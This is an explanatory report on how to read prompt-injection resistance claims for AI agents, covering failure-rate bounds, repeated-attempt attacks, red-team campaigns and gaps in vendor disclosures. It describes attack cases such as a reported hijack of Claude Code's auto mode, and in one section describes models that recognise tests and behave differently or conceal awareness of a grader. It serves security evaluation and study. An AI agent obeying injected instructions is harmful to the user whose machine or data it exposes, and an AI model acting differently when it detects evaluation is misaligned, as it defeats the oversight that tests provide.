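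This is a problem for a test like the one by Trajectory Labs. A tester could check the grader against the 42 and 137 successful attacks on Codex, which used the same scenarios, but that would measure how well the grader recognizes Codex's failures, not Claude Code's. Claude Code failed too rarely to provide its own set of known failures, even with its permission checks off. The tester would have to stage failures in Claude Code's log format or read all 720 logs.

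## From one attempt to an attacker's many attempts

A failure rate per run is an attacker's chance of success on one attempt. Attackers can often try again, so a rate that looks negligible for one attempt may be serious over a thousand.

An agent with failure rate $p$ passes $k$ independent runs with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one failure in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Failure rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
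|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | practically 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 0.10% | 1.0% | 63% |

When $kp$ is well below 1, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is close to $kp$. An attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once after about $0.69/p$ attempts. If auto mode failed 0.415% of the time in every scenario, the highest rate consistent with 720 clean runs, an attacker would reach even odds after 167 attempts.

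### One persistent attacker or one page with many readers

An attacker who keeps emailing the same assistant needs to succeed only once, but Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

An attacker can also put one injection on a public web page and wait. Anthropic warns that a single such page can compromise any agent that reads it, without the attacker having to target anyone. Here $k$ is the number of agents that read the page, and the expected number of victims, $kp$, matters more than the chance of at least one. If 10,000 agents read the page and the failure rate $p$ is 0.1%, the expected number of victims is ten.

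That expected number is the same whether or not the attempts are independent, but the chance of at least one victim is not. Suppose an injection has a 0.1% chance of working on all the agents that read it, and otherwise works on none. The expected number of victims is still ten, but the chance of at least one is 0.1%, rather than the 99.995% it would be if the attempts were independent.

### Why measured curves are flatter than the formula

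Published curves average over many scenarios, and putting such an average into the formula overestimates the attacker's success, as the example of agent A showed. The attacker succeeds early in scenarios where the agent is weak. The scenarios where the attacker has still not succeeded after ten attempts are mostly ones where the agent is strong, so further attempts succeed less often.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published a chart of attack success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Willison (2025) transcribed the chart in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The system card for Opus 5 gives similar figures from a newer benchmark, for up to 15 attempts. The table's last column applies the formula to the one-attempt rate and allows for rounding in that rate.

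| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 2.2% to 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 6.5% to 7.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37% to 38% |

For Opus 4.5, the first attempt succeeded in 4.7% of scenarios. In scenarios where all earlier attempts had failed, the success rate averaged about 3.9% per attempt from the second to the tenth, and 0.65% from the eleventh to the hundredth.

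The gap for Opus 5 is small. The unrounded one-attempt rate could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.25%, and at the low end the formula nearly matches the measured 2.0%. But the benchmark has only 28 scenarios, and 2.0% of 28 is about half a scenario. The figures would fit an agent that fails 5.3% of attempts in one scenario and never fails in the other 27. In that case, the attack success rate would level off at 3.6% (one scenario in 28) as the number of attempts grew.

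The 63.0% for Opus 4.5 probably includes attacks by the user, which are not prompt injection as defined here, although The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported it as a prompt injection rate. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 has two charts from this benchmark. One covers only instructions hidden in outside data, and the other adds attacks by the user, which raised success rates for every model. In February 2026, after correcting errors in the benchmark's grading, Anthropic gave a figure of 16.5% for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts, covering only hidden instructions in 19 scenarios. The higher figures still show how the curve flattens, but 16.5% is the better estimate of resistance to injection.

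### What counts as an attempt

| Test | One attempt | What the published rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming benchmark (Opus 4.5) | One query with an attack from a fixed collection | Chance of at least one success in 1, 10 or 100 attempts |
| Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark (Opus 5) | One attack from a set of 1,130 | Chance of at least one success in 1, 10 or 15 attempts |
| Public competition on indirect injection | One chat between a participant's attack and a model | Successful attacks divided by all chats |
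| CAISI's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The same attack again | Average success after 25 attempts |

The security firm Gray Swan built the first two benchmarks from attacks that people had submitted in its competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the older one was made. Gray Swan filtered the successful submissions with a stricter grader, then took up to five for each combination of scenario and model, 4,700 in all. For Anthropic's tests, it chose attacks that had worked on several models. The 4.7% is therefore the success rate of attacks already known to work, and an attacker's first idea would probably succeed less often.

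In these benchmarks, a scenario fixes the attacker's goal but not the wording of the injection, so ten attempts can mean ten different injections. CAISI instead repeated the same attacks. The two methods can produce very different success rates. Suppose an agent always obeys 5% of injections and never obeys the rest. An attacker who repeats one randomly chosen injection ten times succeeds 5% of the time, while an attacker who tries ten different ones succeeds 40% of the time.

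CAISI's average rose from 57% to 80% across five tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, so the average is a poor measure of the risk of the worst outcome. CAISI recommends testing with repeated attempts when an attacker can easily retry.

Even within one dataset, the success rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, participants could look at the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. The 271,588 chats led to 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, a success rate of 3.2% per chat or 12.8% per submission.

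### Estimating success within k attempts from recorded runs

If a tester runs a scenario $n$ times and records $c$ failures, putting $c/n$ into the formula will, on average, underestimate the attacker's chance of success within $k$ attempts. For an agent that fails 10% of the time, the true chance of a failure within ten attempts is 65%. Estimates from ten runs average only 49%, largely because a third of the tests record no failure and give an estimate of zero.

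A better method is to imagine drawing $k$ of the $n$ recorded runs at random, without replacement. The chance that the draw contains at least one failure is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

This estimator is unbiased, meaning it equals the true chance on average, if the runs are independent and the tester fixed $n$ in advance. With one failure in ten runs and $k=5$, it gives 50%, while the formula gives 41%. The tester calculates it for each scenario and then averages the results.

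The fraction alone estimates the chance that all $k$ runs pass. *DUMA-Bench* uses it to measure how consistently agents stay secure over one to five runs, with five recorded runs per task. For an injection test, the two estimates add up to one because the attacker fails only if the agent passes every time.

In the Trajectory Labs test, where $n$ was ten, Codex in Auto-review mode failed 5.83% of single attempts. Its estimated failure rate within ten attempts could be anywhere from 6.9%, if the 42 failures came from five scenarios, to 58.3%, if each came from a different scenario.

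Stopping each scenario at its first successful attack saves runs and still gives the correct share of scenarios broken within the limit. However, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes, stopping on the grader's verdict can change which responses the test generates. With early stopping, the tester also has fewer runs from weak scenarios than from strong ones and can't use the unbiased estimator.

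### Predicting success beyond the tested number of attempts

The unbiased estimator needs at least $k$ recorded runs per scenario, so ten runs can't give an estimate for a hundred attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fill the gap with the beta-binomial model, which describes how failure rates vary between scenarios. If $S(n)$ is the share of scenarios that survive $n$ attempts, the share that survive a larger number $N$ is approximately

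$$S(N) \approx S(n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

where $a$ is the first parameter of the fitted Beta distribution. If $a$ is 1, ten times as many attempts leave a tenth of the survivors standing. If $a$ is 0.4, they leave 40%. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small $a$ means rapidly growing risk, but their formula implies the opposite.)

They tested this on 159 harmful requests made directly to chat models, using three automated attacks, two models and two graders. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the rate of success within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Putting each request's observed rate into the formula gave an average error of 12.04 points. That method underestimates the risk because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets a predicted rate of zero for any number of attempts. In one case the true rate was 92.6%, and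 they predicted 89.4%, while the method using observed rates gave 77.2%.

These results are encouraging, but the true success rates within 1,000 attempts were all between 72% and 100%, so the same accuracy may not hold for an agent that fails 2% of the time within 15 attempts. Even for Opus 4.5, a beta-binomial model fitted to the figures for one and ten attempts predicts about 85% at 100 attempts, well above the measured 63.0%.

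A simpler model fits all three Opus 4.5 figures better. If the agent fails 7.5% of attempts in 63% of scenarios and never fails in the rest, the curve passes through 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%, then stays at 63%. But if the agent fails an average of once in 10,000 attempts in the remaining scenarios, the three figures hardly change, while the attacker's success rate within 10,000 attempts rises to 86%. A test that stops at a hundred attempts can't distinguish between these two agents.

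Extrapolation is reasonable if the later attempts would come from the same source as the recorded ones, against the same version of the agent, and if failures occurred in enough scenarios to show how failure rates vary between them. It doesn't cover an attacker who learns between attempts. There is some experimental support for extrapolating to about ten times the number of attempts tested, at least for direct requests. The tester can also check the model by fitting it to the first tenth of the runs and seeing how well it predicts the rest.

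With no failures there is nothing to fit, but the tester can still calculate an upper bound. For similar scenarios and $k$ of at least ten, the 720 clean runs bound the attacker's chance within $k$ repeats of the same injection at

$$1-0.05^{k/720}$$

This is 4.08% for ten attempts, 34% for a hundred and 98% for a thousand. These figures require no assumption about how failure rates vary across scenarios, because among all agents with the same chance of surviving ten attempts, one with equal rates in every scenario is the least likely to survive more than ten. So even 720 runs without a failure are very little evidence that the agent would resist an attacker who can try a thousand times.

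### Comparing rates over different numbers of attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates over many attempts and over a single attempt measure different things, so comparing them can't show which system is safer or which attack is stronger. Their main example is a published comparison that reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for its rival. The 89% came from choosing the best of 392 responses to each request, while the rival's rate came from one response to each. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

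In their own experiment, they sent each plain harmful request 50 times at a high temperature and got at least one harmful response to 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised attacks had reached 88% on the same model with about as many attempts, although a different grader judged the responses. Much of that attack's apparent strength may therefore have come from repetition.

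The ranking of two systems or attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was weaker than another on a single attempt but stronger by the fifteenth. In a computer-use test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Opus 4.5 system card, safeguards cut the success rate of single attacks from 14.2% to 9.1%. Within 200 attempts, however, the attacker succeeded in 92.9% of scenarios with safeguards and 85.7% without. That difference may be a single scenario, but the safeguards no longer showed the benefit they had on the first attempt.

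Results on the same benchmark can be compared across different numbers of attempts when the agent that faced more attempts failed less often. An attacker's success rate within $k$ attempts can't fall as $k$ grows, so that agent is the more resistant of the two on that benchmark. Anthropic makes this comparison between Opus 5, at 2.0% within fifteen attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol, at 3.1% on one. Opus 5's 2.0% can't be compared in this way with Opus 4.5's 63.0%, because the scenarios and attacks differ as well as the number of attempts.

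Chouldechova and colleagues add that testers often can't correct a mismatch afterwards because their records aren't detailed enough. Testers who kept every run's result can use the unbiased estimator to recalculate both rates for the same number of attempts, which can't exceed the smaller number of runs per scenario.

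## What a clean result says about attacks that were not tested

Every bound so far applies only to the injections a tester chose, or to others drawn from the same source. Attackers can use different ones, and they have good reason to, since vendors train their models against well-known attacks.

### The assumption that links a test to an attack

A clean result puts an upper bound on the failure rate for the mix of injections that the tester drew from. Attackers use a different mix, chosen partly by looking for what works. The agent may fail only on injections that are rare in the tester's mix but common in the attackers'. In that case, the test's bound does not limit the failure rate under attack, no matter how many runs the tester made.

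Kaur makes the same argument about any test that draws inputs from one distribution to support a claim about another. Suppose an agent obeys every injection of one kind, and that kind makes up a millionth of the tester's mix. The agent has a 97% chance of passing even the 29,956-run plan for a 0.01% failure rate, but an attacker who uses only that kind succeeds every time. A longer test doesn't solve this, because the agent could still pass while obeying every injection of an even rarer kind.

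To say anything about deployment, the tester needs an assumption that links the two mixes. One possibility is that no group of injections is more than $c$ times as common in deployment as in the test. Then

$$p_{\text{deployment}} \le c \; p_{\text{test}}$$

The 720 clean runs give an upper bound of 4.08% for similar scenarios. If $c$ is 10, the bound for deployment is 41%, and if $c$ is 25 or more, it exceeds 100% and is useless.

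A tester might instead assume that at most 5% of the injections in deployment are of a kind the test couldn't have included. In the worst case the agent obeys all of those, so the bound becomes $0.95 \times 4.08\% + 5\%$, or 8.9%. More runs could reduce the first term, but the bound would stay above 5%.

### Accidental triggers and deliberate attacks

A clean result plausibly extends to untested messages when the instructions in them are there by accident. For example, an agent that sorts a company's email will see ordinary sentences such as "please forward this to accounting", and it might mistake one for an order from its user. If the tester draws 2,995 messages at random from last month's mail and the agent handles all of them correctly, the failure rate on that month's mail is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Next month's mail will probably be much the same, because the senders don't know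 about the agent and gain nothing when it fails. The tester can check this by comparing earlier months.

A deliberate attacker can discard injections that fail and use one that works. Suppose the agent obeys 0.1% of the injections in a broad class, and an attacker tries 1,000 of them on a private copy of the product. The attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and will then send it to victims. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models in their competition, at least half worked again on the same model. At a rate of one half, that injection would have about a 50% chance of working on each victim, 500 times the 0.1% that a random sample of the class would have shown.

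Many attackers copy injections they find online rather than write their own. A test built from known injections is a reasonable guide to how an agent will handle those attackers, at least until someone publishes a new injection.

Nobody has good data on how closely tests resemble real attacks. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real questions that people had asked chatbots. In textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 to 0.19 against each other but only about 0.06 against the real questions. The benchmarks therefore don't resemble ordinary use, as one would expect of a collection of attacks. To find out whether they resemble real attacks, researchers would need a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. Kaur thinks building one is more urgent than making the benchmarks bigger.

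### What followed the 720 clean attempts

Anthropic published the Trajectory Labs result on August 7, 2026. On August 26, Johann Rehberger reported that he had got Claude Code, with Opus 5 in auto mode, to run an attacker's code on the user's machine. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the main attack worked in three of five runs. A second version worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another.

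Five runs give only a rough estimate of a success rate. The exact two-sided 95% interval is 14.7% to 94.7% for three successes in five, and 28.4% to 99.5% for four in five. Rehberger called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive", according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

Even so, five runs are enough to show that this attack succeeds far more often than the average one in the Trajectory Labs test. If it succeeded at the average rate of 0.415%, the chance of three or more successes in five runs would be about one in 1.4 million.

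Both results can be true because, as Crosley points out, Rehberger's attack was not among the 72 scenarios. The 0.415% bound applies to the average attack success rate over those scenarios. If his attack were added as a 73rd scenario and succeeded 60% of the time, while the agent resisted every attempt in the other 72, the average would be only 0.8%. The broader bound of 4.08% is also consistent with his result, since up to one in 25 similar scenarios could be this bad without making 72 clean ones surprising. But Rehberger searched for an attack that worked instead of drawing one at random, so his success doesn't show how common such attacks are.

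Whether these runs count as failures in the sense used here is also debatable. Willison at first treated the attack as prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that it wasn't a classic case, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. On a strict reading, these runs don't count against the agent's record of resisting injected instructions, even though the user's machine ran the attacker's code. Willison also quotes Rehberger's observation that in a few runs Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the malicious process, but auto mode blocked the command.

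Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without treating the attack as a vulnerability. He says the company described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and no security guarantee. Rehberger thinks this contradicts the advertised rate of 0%. Crosley thinks the two statements are compatible but that Anthropic should never have marketed the rate as a property of the product. Crosley seems right, since the 0% rate applies only to the 72 scenarios tested and Anthropic disclaimed any guarantee beyond them.

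Anthropic's announcement already included a worse result from a different set of attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. Auto mode's classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. This test measured only whether the classifier would block a harmful action, while an attack in the Trajectory Labs test also had to get the model to attempt one. The classifier therefore lets some attacks through, but the 7% is not a failure rate for the whole agent.

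### Testing with attackers who adapt

To support a claim about attackers who adapt, the tester needs a red team of people or programs that attack the agent, study its responses and try again. These attempts are not independent runs with a fixed failure rate, so the earlier formulas don't apply to them.

Kaur's solution is to count a whole campaign as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the response to the last, has completed one trial. The next trial has to use a different operator or random seed, with nothing carried over. Kaur expects that the most common misuse of this method in the evaluator's favor will be to count each message as a trial.

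Campaigns are expensive, so few are run and the direct bounds are weak. If five independent campaigns all fail, the upper bound on the chance that another one like them succeeds is 45%. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 failed campaigns.

A few campaigns can still be strong evidence if the red team is good at telling weak agents from strong ones. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a campaign breaks an unsafe agent and $q_0$ the chance that it breaks an acceptably safe one. A failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the agent is safe by

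$$\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}$$

In Kaur's earlier example, $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.1, so each failed campaign multiplies the odds by nine. The table compares this red team with three others. The last row is an added example of a team that rarely succeeds.

| Breaks unsafe agents | Breaks safe agents | Odds of safety after one failed campaign | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 times higher | 59,049 times |
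| 90% | 85% | 1.5 times | 7.6 times |
| 90% | 90% | unchanged | unchanged |
| 20% | 1% | 1.2 times | 2.9 times |

The first three teams succeed equally often against unsafe agents, but their failures differ greatly in how strongly they suggest that an agent is safe. Five failed campaigns by the second team are weaker evidence than one by the first. A team that breaks almost every agent has probably been given too much help, such as control over the user's own request, so its rare failures may just be bad luck. The fourth team fails so often against unsafe agents that one more failure is only weak evidence of safety.

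To measure $q_1$, the tester runs campaigns against a positive control (a known vulnerable agent). If the red team breaks the control in five campaigns out of five, the lower 95% bound on $q_1$ is only 55%. At that bound, with $q_0$ at 0.1, a failed campaign against the real target multiplies the odds of safety by 2. The multiplier would be 9 if $q_1$ were 90%, but to show that $q_1$ is at least that high, the team would have to break the control 29 times out of 29. The control's weakness should also resemble the flaws the real target might have, because breaking an agent with no defences doesn't show that the team could find a subtle flaw in a well-defended one.

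Testing with campaigns still requires assuming that real attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the red team. This assumption is easier to judge than one about texts nobody has written yet, because the tester can at least compare the two groups' budgets, time and experience.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a competition that Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026, is one large public test of this kind. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

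Opus 4.5 looks safer in the overall rates than in the results by scenario. At least one attack succeeded against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. For every model, successes also rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

The attempts were far from independent. One participant contributed 63 successful attacks that were almost copies of each other, and together these worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. For scenarios in which agents used tools, Dziemian and colleagues give a success rate of 4.82% with a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow is justified only if nearly every attempt counts as separate evidence. Most models faced between 130 and 160 participants, and that number is a better guide to how much evidence there is about each model.

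The competition included a positive control, since the same crowd broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios. If we treat each scenario as one campaign by the whole crowd, the lower bound on its success rate against an agent like Gemini is 92%, so its failure rate is at most 8%. The crowd failed against Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios, or 65%. It is therefore at least eight times as likely to fail in a scenario against an agent like Opus 4.5 as against one like Gemini. This figure is rough because Gemini faced more attempts (19,600, compared with 12,000 for Opus 4.5) and the same attack often worked in several scenarios.

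Dziemian and colleagues then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Of those that had worked against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, none worked against Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked against Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models. A strong agent will therefore do well on attacks collected from weaker ones, but that result is weak evidence of how it would handle attacks designed for it.

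This matters for the Trajectory Labs test, whose attacks had been tuned to Claude Opus 4.7. Using attacks that were new to every model makes the comparison with Codex fairer, but it also means nobody had adapted them to the newer Claude models or to auto mode. The Codex results show that the attacks could break a vulnerable agent, but they worked poorly against recent Claude models even before auto mode was switched on.

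### Are adaptive tests too harsh?

In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic calls its adaptive tests "deliberately permissive" toward the attacker, who can optimize against the exact test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually have neither advantage, because they don't know the target's setup and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Dziemian and colleagues similarly regard their Arena rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because participants saw the whole conversation before writing their injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause.

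The argument is strong for an agent that a company built for itself and keeps private. It is much weaker for a product like Claude Code, because anyone with a subscription can practise on their own copy without alerting the eventual victim. The attacker still has to guess what files the victim has and what the victim will ask for, but if the injection is on a popular web page, those guesses don't have to be right for every visitor.

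Some features of these tests also favor the agent. In most Arena scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply did not reveal the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its official rate is 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, the corresponding figure works out to roughly 2% instead of 0.5%. The averages also include clumsy attempts by beginners, and attackers had only one turn to succeed. A skilled attacker could therefore succeed at a higher rate than those published.

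Anthropic's coding test gave the attacker less of an advantage than the general description suggests. The automated attacker had trained on the same scenarios but against earlier models, and Anthropic then used it against Opus 5. In the test with graphical interfaces, the attacker trained directly on the test cases. The 0.56% success rate in coding may therefore be low partly because the attacks were better suited to older models.

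### Agents that recognize a test

A test can also mislead if the agent behaves differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. The assistant in the hackmyclaw experiment, for example, noted in its memory that it seemed to be part of a security exercise.

*Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. A tester who discarded every run in which the model mentioned being tested would therefore keep most of the runs in which it had identified the evaluation.

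Suppose an agent recognizes a test in a share $g$ of runs, always resists in those, and fails at rate $p$ in the others. The measured failure rate is then $(1-g)\,p$. If $g$ is 80%, the bound of 0.415% from 720 clean runs becomes a bound of 2.1% on $p$, the failure rate when the agent believes the situation is real. If the agent recognizes every run as a test, the results give no bound on $p$. Kaur adds that combining several tests may not help, because the agent may follow the same cautious strategy in all of them.

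The figures for Opus 4.6 don't show that recognizing a test makes a model more resistant to injection. It could even make an agent less resistant, if the agent is less careful with bank details it believes are fake. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 reports that the model said it suspected a test less often than several other recent Claude models did, for reasons Anthropic couldn't identify. But analyses of the model's internal activity found cases where it was aware of a grader without mentioning it, so a lack of stated suspicion is weak evidence that the model didn't realize it was being tested.

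A tester can put the same injections into both the usual test environment and copies of real work sessions, with private data replaced, and compare how often the agent fails. If it almost never fails, the tester can compare a more common behavior, such as how often it warns the user about the injection. A large difference between the two settings would be a reason to distrust the bound.

### Updates that end a bound's validity

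Even a perfect test covers only the version tested. Trajectory Labs used Claude Code v2.1.205, the latest version on July 17. By September 1 the product had reached v2.1.257, which, according to Crosley, stopped auto mode from approving certain risky actions. The release notes don't show whether this would have stopped Rehberger's attack. Like the zero in 720, his success rates therefore apply only to the version he tested.

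An update can improve an agent on average and still make it worse against some attacks. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier, it caught about half of the attacks in Apollo's held-out set that it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the old version missed 120 attacks in 1,000, the new one would catch about 60 of them and miss about 18 that the old one caught. The tests behind a clean result for the old version could include some of those 18.

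Changing the model can have a much larger effect. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 3.70% against Opus 5 and 29.7% against Claude Mythos 5, all with thinking on. In the coding test, Mythos 5 did slightly better than Opus 5. A vendor therefore can't assume that a newer or more capable model will resist attacks as well as the old one, or that good results in one setting will carry over to another.

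Small updates are a problem mainly because there are so many. If each of the 52 steps in the version number between July 17 and September 1 had a 1% chance of seriously weakening the agent, the chance that at least one did would be 41%. If the tester reran 59 scenarios once each after an update and saw no failures, that would put an upper bound of 5% on the new version's failure rate on similar scenarios. This would catch a large drop in resistance, but the tester would have to repeat all 720 runs to restore the 0.415% bound on the original 72 scenarios.

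## What a published resistance claim must state

The 720 clean runs from Trajectory Labs support an upper bound on the attack success rate of 0.415% for the 72 scenarios tested, 4.08% for similar scenarios, and none for attacks from a different source. If a vendor publishes only "0%", readers can't calculate these bounds or tell which one applies to them.

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, which a laboratory would fill in for each model and type of harm. The central fields are the unit of a trial, the exact numbers of trials and harmful outcomes in that unit, the correlation within clusters and the upper bound. Another field is for the strongest claim the test supports. Kaur calculates that 720 independent clean runs support a tenfold shift in the odds toward safety if the feared failure rate is 1%, but only an upper bound if the feared rate is 0.1%.

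Laboratories already have the counts the template needs, but Kaur is wrong that they have all the data. They need extra runs to measure the success rate against a positive control, and they can't estimate the correlation from a clean test. Kaur accepts an upper bound on the correlation instead, but the only bound that needs no further assumption is 1.

The template also has gaps for testing agents. Kaur points out that a measured rate depends on the scoring rule and the sampling protocol as well as the model, but the template has no field for the grader's errors or the temperature. It also lacks fields for broken runs and the stopping rule. The list below adds these and leaves out whatever a reader can calculate from the rest.

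| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| System | Versions of the model and harness, active safeguards, test dates | The bound holds only for that version, and the safeguards may account for the whole result |
| Source of the scenarios | Who wrote them, how the tester chose them, which agent the attacks were tuned to | The bound covers only injections from that source |
| Unit of analysis | Run, scenario or campaign | For similar scenarios, counting runs instead of scenarios turns 4.08% into 0.415% |
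| Counts | Scenarios, runs and failures as whole numbers, with failures listed by scenario | The 42 failures of Codex could come from five scenarios or from 42 |
| Broken runs | Number for each cause, and what the tester did with them | Ten late breaks in 720 runs can raise the bound from 0.42% to 2.34% |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, seeds | An agent that obeys 10% of the time in normal use may never fail at temperature 0 |
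| Stopping rule | Planned number of runs, permitted stopping points, earlier tests of the same version | Two unplanned extensions nearly double the chance of passing an agent at the limit |
| Grader | Definition of failure, share of known failures caught, false alarms | A grader that can't see one kind of failure will never report it |
| Bound | Value, confidence, one-sided or two-sided, method | Methods in common use give 0.27% to 0.53% for the same 720 runs |
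| Attacker's budget | Attempts allowed, and what the attacker sees between them | A 1% failure rate per attempt becomes 63% over a hundred |

The vendor could cover several rows at once by publishing a file with one line per run, giving the scenario number, software version and verdict. Readers could then calculate the correlation and the success rate over several attempts themselves. The file need not include the attack text, so publishing it would not help attackers much.

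### What laboratories publish

Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures, and only one result in them came with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. That result is presumably the 4 flagged prompts out of 328 in the Claude 2 model card, which was one of the nine. No developer reported the correlation between results.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 does better on prompt injection. For each model in its adaptive tests, it gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success, with and without safeguards. For the browser test, it also states that none of the 129 environments appeared in training, that the agent always sees the attack, and that a program checks whether the attack succeeded. Because no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode, readers can use these details to calculate an upper bound of 2.30% on its average failure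 rate in similar scenarios.

The card doesn't give that bound or any other for its injection tests. According to notes under the tables, the rankings don't account for the margin of error, but the tables don't include the margins. The same card does include them for a test of election-related conversations. The card also gives percentages without counts, so readers can't resolve an inconsistency in one of the rates. Opus 5 is listed as failing 3.70% of the browser attempts without safeguards, but no whole number of failures in 1,290 attempts gives that rate, since 47 would be 3.64% and 48 would be 3.72%. Either Anthropic rounded to 3.7% and added a zero, or some attempts broke and the total was not 1,290.

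OpenAI published less about its main test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, "averaged per defender query". The text doesn't define a query or give the number of queries or scenarios. OpenAI does print 95% intervals for its tests of jailbreaks in the same card. (The card dates from September, and the company has since issued OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).)

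A resistance score published without counts can spread quickly. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) takes its headline score from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's October card for the model. That score could come from 5 failures in 174 queries, which would be compatible with a true failure rate from 0.9% to 6.6%. It could also come from 287 failures in 10,000, which would narrow the range to about 2.5% to 3.2%. Cross treats the remaining 2.87% as attacks that get through in practice. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* is more careful with similar figures for an earlier model, explaining that they measure successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

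A claim must also state where the attacks came from. If GPT-6 Astra failed 0.21% of attempts in every scenario, an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts 3.1% of the time, and uneven failure rates would only lower that figure. But on a benchmark from Gray Swan, the firm behind the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time. Gray Swan's attacks must therefore have been more effective than those in OpenAI's test, unless the two tests used different versions of the system.

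A resistance claim must identify the set of attacks used as well as the benchmark. Anthropic's card gives GPT-5.6 Sol a 20.0% attack success rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, while OpenAI's gives the same model 27.0%. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI used 1,810 from the first two quarters. Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% also come from two different tests, so they aren't directly comparable.

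OpenAI's best reporting is in the card's appendix on dots, its always-on agents. One test had 100 valid runs, each of which delivered 500 emails to the agent. In each run, 166 of the emails were attacks written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. Treating each email as a trial gives an upper bound of 0.018%, while treating each run as a trial gives 2.95%. The run-based figure is safer because emails in the same run aren't independent, as the hackmyclaw experiment showed.

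In a second test, GPT-Red refined a single email using the agent's responses, and none of its 2,638 valid attempts succeeded. These attempts formed 100 chains. Under Kaur's rule that a campaign is one trial, the upper bound on the chance that another such chain succeeds is again 2.95%. OpenAI doesn't report how often GPT-Red's emails worked against a weaker agent in this test, so there is no positive control. Human red-teamers found weaknesses in dots. OpenAI says it is still addressing known vulnerabilities, but that the attacks typically needed a lot of setup and were often hard to reproduce.

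### What official guidance covers

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft called AI 800-2, one of two documents on evaluation statistics that the US government published in 2026. CAISI opened the draft for comment until March 31. Its practices are voluntary and are meant to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers urged CAISI to consider their findings on agent reliability.

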